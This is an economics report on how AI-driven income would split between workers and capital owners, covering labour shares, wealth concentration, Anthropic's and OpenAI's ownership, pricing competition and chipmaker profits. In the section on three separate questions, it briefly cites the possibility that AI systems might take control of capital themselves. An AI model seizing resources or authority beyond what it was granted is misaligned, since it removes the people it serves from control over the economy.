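# Who would receive the profits from AI in intermediate and extreme takeoffs

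## What does it mean for AI profits to go to capital owners?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work that employers used to pay people for, and they may come to do most or all of it. To study who would receive the income from what these systems produce, economists use an old distinction between income from working and income from owning things. Many expect AI to move income from workers to owners. Economists disagree about how much would move, to which owners and for how long, and the answers depend heavily on whether production still needs people for at least some tasks.

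Capital here means everything productive other than human work, including machines, buildings, chips, software and land. A barber's scissors are capital, and so is a data centre. A capital owner may be a pension fund, a family with a house, or a founder with shares in an AI company.

### How income divides

In an economy that produces 100 units of goods and services a year, workers might receive 60 as wages and benefits, and the owners of capital the other 40 as rent, interest, dividends and earnings that companies keep. The labour share is then 60 percent and the capital share 40 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from this split as the conventional one for the United States. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts the capital share of rich countries at 20 to 40 percent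 for most of their history, with some recent American figures above that.

Published labour shares are often lower than 60 percent because statisticians count different things. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a share of 52.8 percent, the lowest in its series, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Wages and salaries alone came to 42 percent in the first quarter, according to the breakdown that accompanies Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind*. Comparing figures from different series can therefore make it look as if the labour share changed when it didn't.

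The remainder is not all corporate profit either. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, points out that it includes taxes on production and imports, which go to the government, and the rent that statisticians impute to homeowners, meaning what they would earn by letting out their own homes. Both grew faster than wages and salaries between early 2015 and early 2026. Long's argument against the claim that shareholders are getting a growing share is weaker. It rests on dividends and interest growing by 52 percent over those years, while wages and salaries grew by 68 percent and the earnings that companies retained grew by 168 percent. But retained earnings also belong to shareholders, who receive them as an increase in the firm's value instead of as cash.

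National income doesn't include increases in share prices, which reflect what buyers expect companies to earn later. The founder of an AI company can therefore become very rich before the company has earned anything, without changing capital's share of national income.

### Pay can rise while the labour share falls

Suppose AI raises output from 100 units to 150 with the same workforce, and the labour share falls from 60 to 48 percent. Workers' income rises from 60 units to 72, while owners' income rises from 40 to 78. If output had risen only to 115, the same 48 percent share would have left workers with about 55 units, less than they had before.

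In both cases, average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, an equation Korinek and colleagues call the wage identity. If output per worker grows by half, as in the first case, pay falls only if the labour share shrinks by more than a third, which here means dropping below 40 percent. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, from the newsletter econjared, explains that the share falls whenever productivity grows faster than inflation-adjusted pay. American wages and salaries rose about 4 percent before inflation in the year to the second quarter of 2026, from $12.88 trillion to $13.39 trillion by the Daily Tidings figures, even as their share of the economy was close to its lowest level since 1929.

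The decline in workers' share of income began before AI and has other causes, so these record lows don't measure AI's effect. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI. Some researchers do think that AI is already holding down pay, as Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) notes.

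### What people mean by profit

In everyday speech, profit is whatever the owners receive. Economists divide it into a normal return, an extra return from scarcity, and economic profit. The distinction matters for AI because these three parts respond to different forces.

The normal return is what capital must earn for people to keep supplying it. In the calibration of Korinek and colleagues, capital is worth about 3.5 times a year's output, so the economy of 100 units has roughly 350 units of capital. Owners receive 11.5 percent of that each year, which makes the 40 units. Wear and obsolescence use up 5 percent of the capital, or about 17 units, leaving a net return of 6.5 percent, or about 23 units. Owners would earn this net return in an ordinary year with no AI boom and no monopolies.

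Capital owners also earn more when firms suddenly want more chips, power plants and data centres than anyone can build in time. In the fastest scenario that Korinek and colleagues study, the net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. On 350 units of capital, the difference would be about 6 units a year. Owners receive this extra income even if they compete fiercely, because the capital they all own is scarce. The return falls again as new capacity is built.

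Economic profit is what a firm earns above the normal return on the capital it uses, usually because competition is limited. If a shortage has raised returns for everyone, that increase doesn't count as economic profit. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 units of capital. At the normal rate of return, it would earn 65 units. In a shortage of computing power, it might earn 83, as would anyone else with the same equipment. If it earns 150 because no rival can match its model, the remaining 67 units are economic profit. A good enough competitor could take that profit away even if no new data centres were built.

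This is hard to measure across a whole economy because companies don't report their normal return separately. Earlier research had generally treated everything not paid to labour as the cost of capital. Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* instead estimated the cost of capital directly, by multiplying the value of the capital by a required rate of return, and counted what remained after labour and capital costs as profit. It found that labour's share and the share covering capital costs had both declined, so economic profit had grown. Its "capital share" is narrower than the one used here, which includes economic profit because owners receive it. Axios reported that Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that the return on capital in American nonfinancial corporations was above historical norms through early 2026. Either scarce capital or weak competition could produce that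 result, so the high return alone doesn't show its source.

Economic profit and the capital share can also move separately. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets, which rules out economic profit, but the capital share in their model still rises as machines take over work. Conversely, one AI company could earn enormous economic profits at the expense of other companies' owners without changing the labour share.

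### Gains that never become anyone's income

Some of the value AI produces goes to its users as consumer surplus, not as wages or dividends. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Someone who would pay 50 dollars a month for an AI assistant and gets it for 20 has a surplus of 30 dollars a month. Only the 20 dollars counts toward national income, and the company's workers, suppliers and owners divide it.

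When AI makes ordinary goods cheaper, each dollar of pay buys more, and statisticians who track prices well will record some of that gain as higher real income. But much AI use takes place at home, where people draft letters, plan meals or ask about a rash. Its value lies largely outside gross domestic product (GDP), so Korinek and colleagues leave it out of their model. That value could be large. Trammell cites the railways, where most of the growth went to the people who bought and sold the goods that trains now carried cheaply, with less going to railway owners and engineers. So even if capital owners received most of the income from AI, they might not receive most of the benefit.

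### Hammers and hands

Whether more capital means a bigger share of income for capital depends on how well capital can produce without workers. In Trammell's example, a person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one is worth less and hands, now scarce, are worth more. The same thing happens to a group of landowners who hold every oasis in a desert. One of them can get richer by digging another oasis, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops, even though they have more water to sell.

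The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. For labour and machines, it is the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines they use per worker when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines. If it is below 1, the two are gross complements, like hammers and hands, and the input that becomes more plentiful gets a smaller share of income. If it is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful input gets a larger share. At exactly 1, the shares stay the same.

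The table shows the effect of doubling the capital in the 100-unit economy while the workforce and technology stay the same. The figures come from the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Income of capital owners | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 125 | 31 | 94 | 75% |
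| 1 | 132 | 53 | 79 | 60% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 136 | 66 | 70 | 51% |

Wages go up in every row, because more equipment makes each worker more productive. But at an elasticity of 0.5, owners earn less in total than they did before they doubled their holdings, because the return on each unit of equipment falls by more than half.

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has long been above 1, so that accumulation by the rich leads to further accumulation. Most of the evidence contradicts this. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which the finding that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States was very robust. He argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced robots and AI.

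A single number for the whole economy doesn't show how such a change would come about, so economists who study automation tend to think of production as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, that either people or machines perform. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, firms give each task to whichever costs less. A machine can completely replace a person within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other (the elasticity is 0.5), since a fast contract review is of limited use to a hospital that has nobody to examine the patient.

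AI can thus replace workers and make other work more valuable at the same time. Suppose the 60 units of wages in the example pay for ten equally costly tasks, and machines take over two of them. Twelve units of pay immediately move to capital, even if firms save little by switching. But as the automated tasks get cheaper, the eight that still need people become relatively more expensive and receive a larger share of total spending, which moves income back toward workers. The balance between these two effects depends on the elasticity across tasks, and published estimates of it lie on both sides of 1.

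### Intermediate and extreme takeoffs

A takeoff is a period when AI advances fast enough to push economic growth far above its usual rate. In an intermediate takeoff, AI takes over a large share of work, but some necessary work still needs people. In an extreme takeoff, machines can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, more cheaply than people can. They can then build more machines without human labour, and growth becomes very fast.

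Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expresses the difference in two short equations. Since the Industrial Revolution, output has followed the form

Y = A F(K, L)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. People can build more capital, but they cannot quickly produce more workers, so labour is the bottleneck and wages have risen with technology. Once AI and robots can do everything that people can, the form becomes

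Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines, meaning AI computing power and robots. Because M is added to L, a machine can take any worker's place, and factories can turn out as many machines as there is money and material for. Labour loses its special position. It has not always had one: before industry, in Korinek's account, land was the scarce input and most people earned a bare subsistence.

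*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. As long as production requires human thinking, the scarcity of that thinking limits how much AI can add to output. Once production no longer requires it, physical capital such as computing hardware and robots becomes the bottleneck.

Whether a takeoff is intermediate or extreme depends on whether production still needs people, and the growth rate is a poor guide to that. In the most dramatic scenario from Korinek and colleagues, called "extreme change", GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 and the labour share falls to 45 percent. But AI in that scenario affects only cognitive work. The model does not include rapid progress in robotics, so electricians, builders and other manual workers keep their tasks, and production still needs them. In this report's terms, the scenario is therefore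 an intermediate takeoff, near the top of the range, and we can infer little from its numbers about an economy in which robots do manual work too.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI and inequality often conflate how income is split between labour and capital, how capital is distributed among its owners, and how secure those owners' claims are. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

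Most of the economic models are about how income is split between labour and capital, but extreme inequality requires both a high capital share and narrow ownership of capital. If every citizen held the same number of shares in one fund that owned everything, even a capital share of 100 percent would not make the society unequal. Concentrated ownership also creates little inequality when the thing owned earns little. Trammell's example is carrots, where two firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's supply with almost no effect on the country's income inequality.

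Capital includes houses, shares in supermarket chains and stakes in private AI companies, and an AI boom could affect these very differently. A household could therefore own a fair amount of capital but none of the kind that benefits.

The economic models mostly assume that capital owners can collect the profits from AI, but a government might tax the income away or seize the assets. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that AI systems themselves might come to control capital, either because managers give them the authority under competitive pressure or because they take it. If these systems respect human property rights, people and AI could both keep accumulating capital. Even then, the AI would capture an increasing share of the economy and all the gains from faster growth.

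## Who owns the capital that AI makes more valuable?

Capital ownership is much more unequal than income in the United States. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell gives a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no stock in 2022.

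### Checking the figures

The Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth is more likely to be too low than too high. Trammell first used 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and replaced it after the report went offline. The Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth allow a rough check. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 percent of households held 32.5 percent of wealth, the next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, the next 40 percent held 28.8 percent and the bottom half held 2.3 percent. These shares would give a Gini coefficient of 0.75 if all the households in each group were equally rich. Since they aren't, the true figure must be higher.

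The top 1 percent's share of wealth is the highest since the series began in 1989, and nearly half of it belongs to the richest 0.1 percent. The wealth of the richest 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown 68 percent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), however, shows that income inequality fell slightly over those three years. Over the same period, the median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose 31 percent to $3.6 million (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*), while the youngest families became poorer.

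Trammell used a 2023 breakdown of stock ownership in which the richest 1 percent owned 54 percent, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent and the bottom half owned 1 percent. Ownership is slightly less concentrated in the latest figures. Beren puts the top 1 percent's share of corporate equities and mutual fund shares at about 51 percent, and the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's share at 1.1 percent. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1 percent held $28.3 trillion and the next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion. If that ratio still holds, the next 9 percent now own 37 or 38 percent, which would give the top tenth about 88 percent and the 40 percent of households below them around 11 percent.

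Stock ownership may not actually have spread since 2023. The notes to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* describe a March 2024 correction of an error in the distribution of several assets, including stocks, so the older breakdown may have been wrong. With the newer shares, the rough calculation gives a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87 for stocks. Trammell's "well over 0.9" is still plausible because ownership is also very unequal within each group, but the published shares alone are no longer enough to show it.

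The Federal Reserve's stock category also differs from what most people mean by "the stock market". It includes shares in private corporations and leaves out 401(k)-style workplace pensions, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. Those pensions are much less concentrated among the rich. The richest 0.1 percent own only 1.2 percent of them, and the rest of the top 1 percent own 10.6 percent.

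Largely because of such accounts, many families own a little stock. Fifty-eight percent of families own some, including those with a stock fund in a retirement plan, and 42 percent own none. But the typical holding in the bottom half was only $12,600, according to *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren 2026). Fewer families pick their own shares: 19 percent did in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren 2026).

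### Why a house is not like a share

People own different kinds of capital, so who profits from AI depends on which kinds it makes more valuable, and on how much people own. Trammell calculates that if everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one index fund that owned all the capital in the country, the American income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 percent. But real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, mostly as homes they own or partly own.

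An inexpensive house is unlikely to gain much value from AI. It isn't used to make chips, robots or electricity, and it isn't a luxury that the newly rich will compete for. In Trammell's example, they might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but will have no interest in the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. The land under the house doesn't help much either. The price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being close to other people and their jobs. Trammell expects both to matter less as automation advances.

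This argument is strongest for ordinary houses once automation is far advanced. Before then, an AI boom could easily raise house prices in the cities where AI companies' employees and investors live, and some owners of modest homes there would profit.

A mortgage makes the owner's position riskier. Someone with a $200,000 house and a $180,000 loan has $20,000 of equity, and loses all of it if the price falls 10 percent. By Beren's account, the bottom half's share of national wealth peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992 and fell below 1 percent after the housing crash. It has only partly recovered.

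Stocks, by contrast, made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the height of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The AI rally helped push the figure up, and households that own stocks would lose money if the rally reversed.

### Firms that most people cannot buy into

Owning a share of the stock market doesn't give someone a share of private firms. Trammell estimates that private firms' share of American nonfinancial corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. Many companies built around AI from the start are private. Founders, early employees and large investors usually own private firms, so ownership is even more concentrated than in public companies.

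Trammell attributes the shift mainly to intangible capital, such as software, designs and know-how. Outsiders can count a company's trucks, but they have trouble judging an unfinished technology, and a company that explained it in enough detail to convince them would be helping its competitors. A large fund can pay experts to investigate in confidence. Small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares, and the company has less reason to go public. Small investors are also at a disadvantage because checking a company costs about the same for a $5,000 investment as for a $50 million one. American securities law has also long limited most private share sales to wealthy or professional investors.

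Companies do eventually go public when they need more money than private investors will supply, and there were some very large listings in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June, making Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). It raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so the public bought about 4 percent of the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November at $83 a share.

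By then, much of the growth had already happened. Amazon had lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares at an agreed price. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts that price at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. People who bought at the public offering paid 16 to 40 times as much as Amazon. Private investors who bought in the spring of 2026 paid $58.90 a share.

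Ordinary investors could own a small part of Anthropic indirectly, long before it went public, through index funds that held Amazon and Google. Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value from January to September 2026, largely because of its Anthropic shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Those gains belong to Amazon's shareholders, but Amazon's shares are distributed about as unequally as other stocks.

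### Money and votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's public filings give an unusually clear picture of who owns a leading AI developer. The table values the largest disclosed stakes in dollars at the offering price, because the percentages in news reports use different share counts. The counts behind Amazon's 14.6 percent and Google's 13.4 percent leave out many shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, while the $1.5 trillion valuation appears to include them.

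| Holder | Value at $83 a share | Part of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, shares | $161 billion | 11% |
| Amazon, notes it has not converted | $128 billion | 9% |
| Google | $147 billion | 10% |
| Seven co-founders together | $140 billion | 9% |
| Buyers in the public offering | $81 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 5% |

The co-founders' figure is based on the 1.69 billion shares they held on 30 September, before any sales in the offering (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Employees and earlier investors hold most of the remaining half. A group of suppliers also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the offering. Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, and the rest of the group includes Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC.

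Votes are distributed differently from rights to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which only Classes A and N carry a right to the company's profits. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Amazon and Google hold Class N, which has the same economic rights but no vote. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board through Class T shares. Employees get limited votes through Class E. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough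 of them stay.

Economic stakes matter more than votes in determining who receives the profits. But the people in control decide whether to pay profits out or reinvest them, and Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission.

The co-founders have also each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offering price, that would be about $112 billion. They can give it away without losing control, since the Class F vote doesn't depend on how many other shares they own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already put 4.6 million of his 245 million shares into charitable funds and still votes them. If the founders keep their pledges, a large part of their gains will go to causes they choose, which would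 reduce their wealth but wouldn't give other households any capital.

### OpenAI and the listed suppliers

OpenAI has published less about its ownership than Anthropic has. When it restructured in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Any shares issued since then would have reduced those percentages. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had filed to go public, but the filing is confidential, so outsiders can't use it to get an ownership table like Anthropic's.

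OpenAI's foundation has a large economic stake in the company and the power to appoint its board, whereas Anthropic's trust has power over Anthropic's board but no economic stake. So if OpenAI becomes much more profitable, around a quarter of the gain could go to the foundation, a charity, to spend on its mission.

The companies that sell chips and computing power to AI developers are mostly publicly traded, and their ownership is broader. Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock hold some of the largest stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon on behalf of clients, including millions of people with retirement accounts. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had a vast fortune in Nvidia shares in 2025, but he owned only between 3 and 4 percent of the company.

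Pension funds and governments also own AI capital. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Singapore's state investor GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority all invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Taiwan's government has long held about 6 percent of TSMC, and Norway's state fund owns shares in nearly all the large listed suppliers. A Norwegian with no investments therefore has some claim on AI profits through the state, while an American with none usually doesn't. Several proposals would change that by giving the public shares in AI companies.

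### Where an extra trillion dollars would go

Suppose that AI-related shares rise in value by $1 trillion, that American households own all of them, and that each wealth group owns the same proportion of these shares as it does of stocks in general. The last column shows each group's gain per household, assuming 135 million households nationwide.

| Wealth group | Share of stocks | Gain | Average gain per household |
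|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 51% | $510 billion | $380,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $370 billion | $30,000 |
| Next 40% | 11% | $109 billion | $2,000 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | $11 billion | $160 |

On average, a household in the top 1 percent would gain more than 2,000 times as much as one in the bottom half. The bottom half's average gain of $160 is misleading, because many of those households own no stock and would gain nothing.

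The table overstates the top 1 percent's gain if workplace pensions hold some of the shares. If pensions held 30 percent of the shares and the rest were distributed as above, the top 1 percent would receive about $390 billion instead of $510 billion. Foreign investors also own part of the American stock market, so American households would not receive the full $1 trillion.

The result changes much more if the whole increase comes from one company that was private until recently. If Anthropic's value rose by $1 trillion and all stakes grew in proportion, the seven co-founders would gain about $94 billion, or $13 billion each before any gifts. Their combined gain would be more than eight times what the bottom half of American households, about 67 million, would share in the first example. Amazon and Google would together gain about $290 billion if Amazon converted all its notes, which would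 benefit their shareholders. Investors who bought in the public offering would gain about $54 billion.

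## Do AI companies keep the gains, or do their customers?

AI can be worth a great deal to its users without making its sellers rich. A seller's profit depends on how far it can raise its price above its costs, and competition limits that even when customers would pay much more.

### Following an $80,000 saving

Suppose an insurance company pays a claims handler $100,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same work with $20,000 of computing. The $20,000 covers chips, electricity and buildings, plus a normal return for their owners. Switching to AI saves $80,000 a year.

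If only one company sells AI that can do the job, it can charge almost as much as the worker cost. If it charges $95,000, the insurer saves $5,000 and the AI company makes $75,000 of economic profit. But if claims handlers would accept $70,000 to keep their jobs, the insurer won't pay more than that for the AI.

A second seller with an equally good and cheap system could push the price down to about $20,000. At any higher price, either company could win all the customers by charging slightly less. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate economic profit. But if the second company's AI needs $35,000 of computing to do the same work, the first company can charge just under $35,000 and keep nearly $15,000. Two equal companies might also avoid a price war by matching each other's high prices, even without an agreement.

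That is harder with many sellers, since any of them can undercut the others. The insurer then saves the full $80,000, at least at first. But other insurers can buy the same AI, and if they cut their premiums to win customers, this one has to follow, and the saving goes to policyholders. An insurer with little competition would keep more of the saving for its shareholders, so capital owners can gain even when AI companies don't.

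Competition among AI companies also does little for customers if chips are scarce. Suppose there are only enough chips to replace one in ten claims handlers. Insurers bid against each other until AI costs almost as much as a claims handler, and AI companies bid against each other for the chips. Most of the saving then goes to the chipmaker if it raises its prices, or to a cloud company that bought chips before the shortage.

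| Situation | Price of the AI | AI company keeps | Owner or maker of chips keeps | Insurer or policyholders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI seller | $95,000 | $75,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Two sellers, one better | $35,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $65,000 |
| Two or more equal sellers that compete on price | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Many equal sellers, scarce chips | $95,000 | $0 | $75,000 | $5,000 |

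A claims handler who loses the job gets none of the $80,000 in any of these cases, except perhaps through cheaper insurance.

### How much innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains his method: if innovators keep most of the benefit, better technology should raise profits and leave prices largely unchanged, but if they keep little, prices should fall.

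Nordhaus's model uses the rate at which innovation raises productivity, the share of the benefit that innovators capture in the first year, and the rate at which their extra profit then erodes as patents expire and competitors copy them. For American business outside farming, Nordhaus put the first-year share at 7 percent and the erosion at 20 percent a year. At those rates, an innovator would capture 2.3 percent of the benefit after five years and less than 1 percent after ten, while the benefit to society continued.

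The 2.2 percent covers only economic profit, so it isn't capital's whole share of the gains. It is also an average, and an AI company could be far from it. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of what their inventions are worth, while weather forecasters, whose methods are public, keep almost nothing.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

For AI, the best direct evidence comes from surveys by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites Nordhaus's figure as "around 3%" and argues that consumers are again getting most of the benefit. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Each person received one random offer of between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month, and accepted or refused. The researchers used the refusals at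 each price to estimate the average payment users would need, then multiplied it by twelve months and by the number of American users.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean payment needed per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment needed per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to an update by one of the researchers, Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from more users.

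The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In March 2026, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If every user had valued AI at the median, the total would have been only about $16 billion. The mean is the right basis for a total, but using it makes the $172 billion estimate depend heavily on how a small group answered a hypothetical question. The true figure could also be higher, because the estimate counts no valuation above $500.

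Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus in the United States with the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for generative AI in 2025. The surplus was about twelve times as large. That ratio doesn't apply to the whole industry, because both figures leave out most of the value of AI to businesses. Almost half of the respondents used AI at work, but they reported its value to themselves, not to their employers, so the survey wouldn't count the insurer's $80,000. AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from consumers and businesses in the third quarter of 2026.

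AI companies have trouble collecting this value, apparently because customers can replace one AI tool with another. The survey question was about giving up every AI tool, and respondents used 2.6 of them on average. Someone who wants $124 to go without any AI for a month might give up one particular chatbot for almost nothing. The price a single company can charge depends much more on that smaller amount.

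### Where the profit was in late 2026

Most of the visible profit was in chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or 67 cents per dollar of sales. The table compares this with the results of the two largest independent AI laboratories in the quarter to September, using figures that Dina (2026) collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

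| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |

OpenAI's loss leaves out some expenses. On its own adjusted measure, Anthropic had a 15 percent margin, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. The revenue figures aren't fully comparable either, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. But these differences are small compared with the gap between the two laboratories and Nvidia, whose after-tax profit of $65.3 billion was more than twice the laboratories' combined revenue.

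If half of the $20,000 spent on computing in the insurance example paid for Nvidia's chips, about $6,700 would be Nvidia's operating profit, and much of that is probably economic profit. So even when AI companies compete their own profits away, customers may not get AI at the lowest possible cost. Nvidia's margin could reflect a shortage of chips, the lack of an equally good rival, or both. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products, would still be very high if it slipped from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the following quarter, as the company expects, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

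Anthropic's accounts make its business look much worse than it is. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), but most of that was not money it spent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half loss to its convertible notes. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

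In late 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of computing costs, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). This suggests that competition had not yet pushed the price of AI down to the cost of running it.

OpenAI, by contrast, spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Its investors were clearly covering costs that its customers were not, though part of the spending went to research on future models rather than to serving current customers. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, mostly for research and running its services, more than its revenue of $13.1 billion (the Chinese news site DoNews gives the breakdown in 杨 (2026), *OpenAI财务数据*).

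Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google are in between. They pay for chips and buildings first and collect the income over several years. Nvidia's sales to the largest data-centre operators were $60.1 billion in the October quarter. A cloud company can report a healthy profit while spending more cash than it takes in, because its accounts spread the cost of a chip over the chip's useful life, but it has to pay the chipmaker much sooner. Whether the spending is profitable depends on what customers later pay for the computing.

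Long contracts protect the cloud companies from some of that risk. Anthropic has signed computing deals worth $630 billion, by Tully's count, and can't cancel about 70 percent of them. If its sales disappoint, it will still owe many of its suppliers, though they will be paid only if Anthropic has the money. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI products.

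Some of the money behind Nvidia's profits comes from cloud companies' other businesses and from investors who expect AI to earn much more later, so those profits don't yet show that AI's final users are paying enough to support the whole industry. If investors' expectations fell, chip orders could fall well before people stopped finding AI useful.

### What happened to railways, electricity and telecoms

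In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six older industries that needed enormous investment. In most of them, the builders eventually earned thin margins or went bankrupt, while their customers prospered. American railways returned an estimated 15 percent a year through 1860, counting indirect benefits. Then capacity caught up with demand, competition reduced margins and many railway companies failed.

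Telecoms followed a similar path much faster. During the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and telecoms companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. Internet companies later built very profitable businesses on the cheap capacity. Airlines have typically kept only 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit, even though many other businesses depend on air travel.

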